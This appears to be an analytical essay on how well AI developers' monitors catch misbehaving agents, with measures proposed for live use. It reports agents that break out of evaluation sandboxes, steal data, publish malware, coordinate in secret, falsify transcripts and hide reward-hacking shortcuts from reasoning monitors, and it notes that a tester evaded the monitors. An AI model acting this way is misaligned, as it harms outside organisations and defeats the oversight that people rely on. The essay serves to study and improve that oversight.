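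### Anthropic's monitors of its own agents

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes two automated monitors that check its internal agents' work after the fact. The share of traffic they cover varies by type. For one major type, agents that reason at length in common programming tools, Claude Opus 4.6 reads all of the output. Other safeguards act sooner. The most autonomous agents run either in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) or with classifiers that can block their actions. An automated reviewer also checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

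This system largely excluded evaluations (tests of what a model can do), especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The blogger thezvi also points to the risk report's disclosure that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored. These were failures of coverage, as was the contractors' unfiltered traffic.

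After the break-ins, Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught them:

| Safeguard | Result on the known incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifiers | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

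These results are valuable because they measure recall on real cases, but there are very few cases. Catching two out of three is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Anthropic also built the new monitors after it knew about the incidents, so the monitors may do worse on unfamiliar incidents.

In the one case the reasoning monitors missed, Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when they saw each result without the earlier transcript. A second monitor that sees only actions and their results might therefore catch cases where the agent's explanation misleads the first.

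Overall, Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned throughout in some way Anthropic has not discovered. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make them look safer in tests than they are in use.

### Low risk, but not because of the monitors

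In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

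If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it won't stay low if they keep improving. The low risk also provides little evidence about the monitors, because an agent that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't cause a catastrophe whether or not it is monitored.

METR had earlier tested the monitors directly by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because these models have to do much of their planning in writing. This conclusion depends on the written plans being honest and the monitors being able to read them.

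### Months late at Anthropic

The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations tested its monitoring in real conditions, and the monitoring failed. The models ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions, because the aim was to measure their full abilities. Anthropic and its outside partner both thought the test environment had no internet connection. Nobody noticed that it did until OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21 and Anthropic began searching its records two days later.

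Anthropic had found three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. It found the fourth, from January, in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Detection therefore took at least 12 weeks for the earliest of the first three and at least six months for the fourth.

The harm had happened long before then. Claude extracted several hundred rows of real data from one organisation's database. In another incident, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used a login stolen from one of them to gain further access. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have worked either.

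A working live monitor would have had time to act, since the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. But the malicious package was public for only about an hour before the package registry's own security systems removed it. To protect those 15 systems, a monitor would have had to stop Claude while it was preparing the package or within minutes of publication.

### Early alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring did better at detection and still failed to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. During evaluations of hacking ability, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. They used the service to reach the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face. Several signals came before OpenAI understood what was happening, according to its OpenAI technical report and its public summary:

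| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that agents had caused | OpenAI took the service offline, closed known routes and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
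| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

An offline test that scored the security tool only on whether it raised a flag would count June 27 as a success. The flag was correct and came one day after agents had taken control of the shared service. The failure was in the response. Similarly, a gunshot sensor can bring officers to the scene sooner without preventing a shooting.

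The July 5 response was stronger, but the agents found a new way onto the internet by July 8, about a day after the evaluations resumed. This was displacement of method, and it happened because OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about without realizing that agents were working together to find more.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI has improved the monitors' recall for exactly this kind of behaviour with hindsight.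 An alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the agents, which they did not do on June 27.

OpenAI has since changed its rule, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false. This reverses the burden of proof, so false alarms will interrupt research more often. OpenAI should therefore report how many pauses turn out to be unnecessary as well as how quickly they happen.

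Complete logs can also be inaccurate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive, which seems to conflict with this finding. A developer could check transcripts against records that agents can't alter, such as network logs stored elsewhere.

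### When agents stop mentioning their shortcuts

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning depend on what the agent writes down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about this. It looks back at a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

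Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further result from the same passage: signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be:

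| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A developer who tracked only the first row would report a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Shots-fired calls in Kansas City also fell without a matching fall in shootings. But the model controls the reports of its own shortcuts, whereas the residents who stopped calling weren't the people firing the guns.

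In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but weaker evidence that it increased the shortcuts, which may have become more common during training anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the example to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

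Developers have to be careful to avoid training on a model's reasoning. Anthropic discovered this year that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

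A developer can watch for this problem by using only agents' finished work to find shortcuts, then checking what share of them the agents' reasoning mentions. That share is the highest recall possible for a monitor that relies on those mentions. In Google's run, the share fell from about 89% to 64%.

### Three measures for live use

Time to detection is the most useful measure to start with, because agents can do a great deal in a few hours. The developer should report it together with the time it took to end the agent's access:

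time to detection = time of first alert − time of first unauthorised action

time to stop = time access ended − time of first unauthorised action.

When OpenAI's agents took control of the shared service on June 26, the time to detection was one day and the time to stop was nine. The eight days in between were a delay in responding, which a better monitor wouldn't have shortened. Averages can hide the worst cases, so a developer should also publish the longest delays. It should include incidents it finds months later, or the figures will cover only what the monitor caught quickly.

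The second measure is the share of known incidents that the monitor caught before a victim, an outside tip or a later search revealed them. The share is zero out of five for Anthropic's four incidents and the Hugging Face break-in. This mostly reflects where the monitors were running rather than how accurate they were.

This share can also mislead in the other direction because of verification bias. If nobody searches for incidents independently, the monitor will have caught every known one first. A developer therefore needs regular searches that don't rely on the monitor's flags, and needs to report how much they covered. To get more cases than real break-ins provide, it can also stage incidents in which a tester plays a misbehaving agent, as METR's researcher did.

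The damage an agent does before anyone stops it comes closest to measuring harm. The developer could count the outside systems the agent entered, the records it copied or deleted and the logins it stole. In simulations, the developer could compare these counts with and without the monitor. The difference would estimate the damage the monitor prevented, but only for agents that behave in simulations as they do in reality.

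Speed matters more for some kinds of damage than for others. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and gives them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. That hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face if the alert had come a day ahead, but not for the malicious package in the Anthropic case, which had about an hour to cause damage. If an action takes effect immediately, a monitor has to block it before a person reviews it.

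### Who can check the figures?

The developer owns the logs, so it decides who else sees them. METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

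To examine the Hugging Face evidence, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. The investigators didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, including its statement that current monitors would have raised the alarm a day early. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

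In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do this job, citing its small staff, its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's power to revoke its access at will. The last objection is the most serious for measuring monitors, because a company could end access just when the delays get longer. Anthropic has promised "employee-like access" for evaluators working inside the company. It has also agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

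The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes. They should also establish when each alert arrived and what staff did next. An auditor could check this from a copy of the alert records that the developer sends out automatically and can't edit later, even if the transcripts must stay private.
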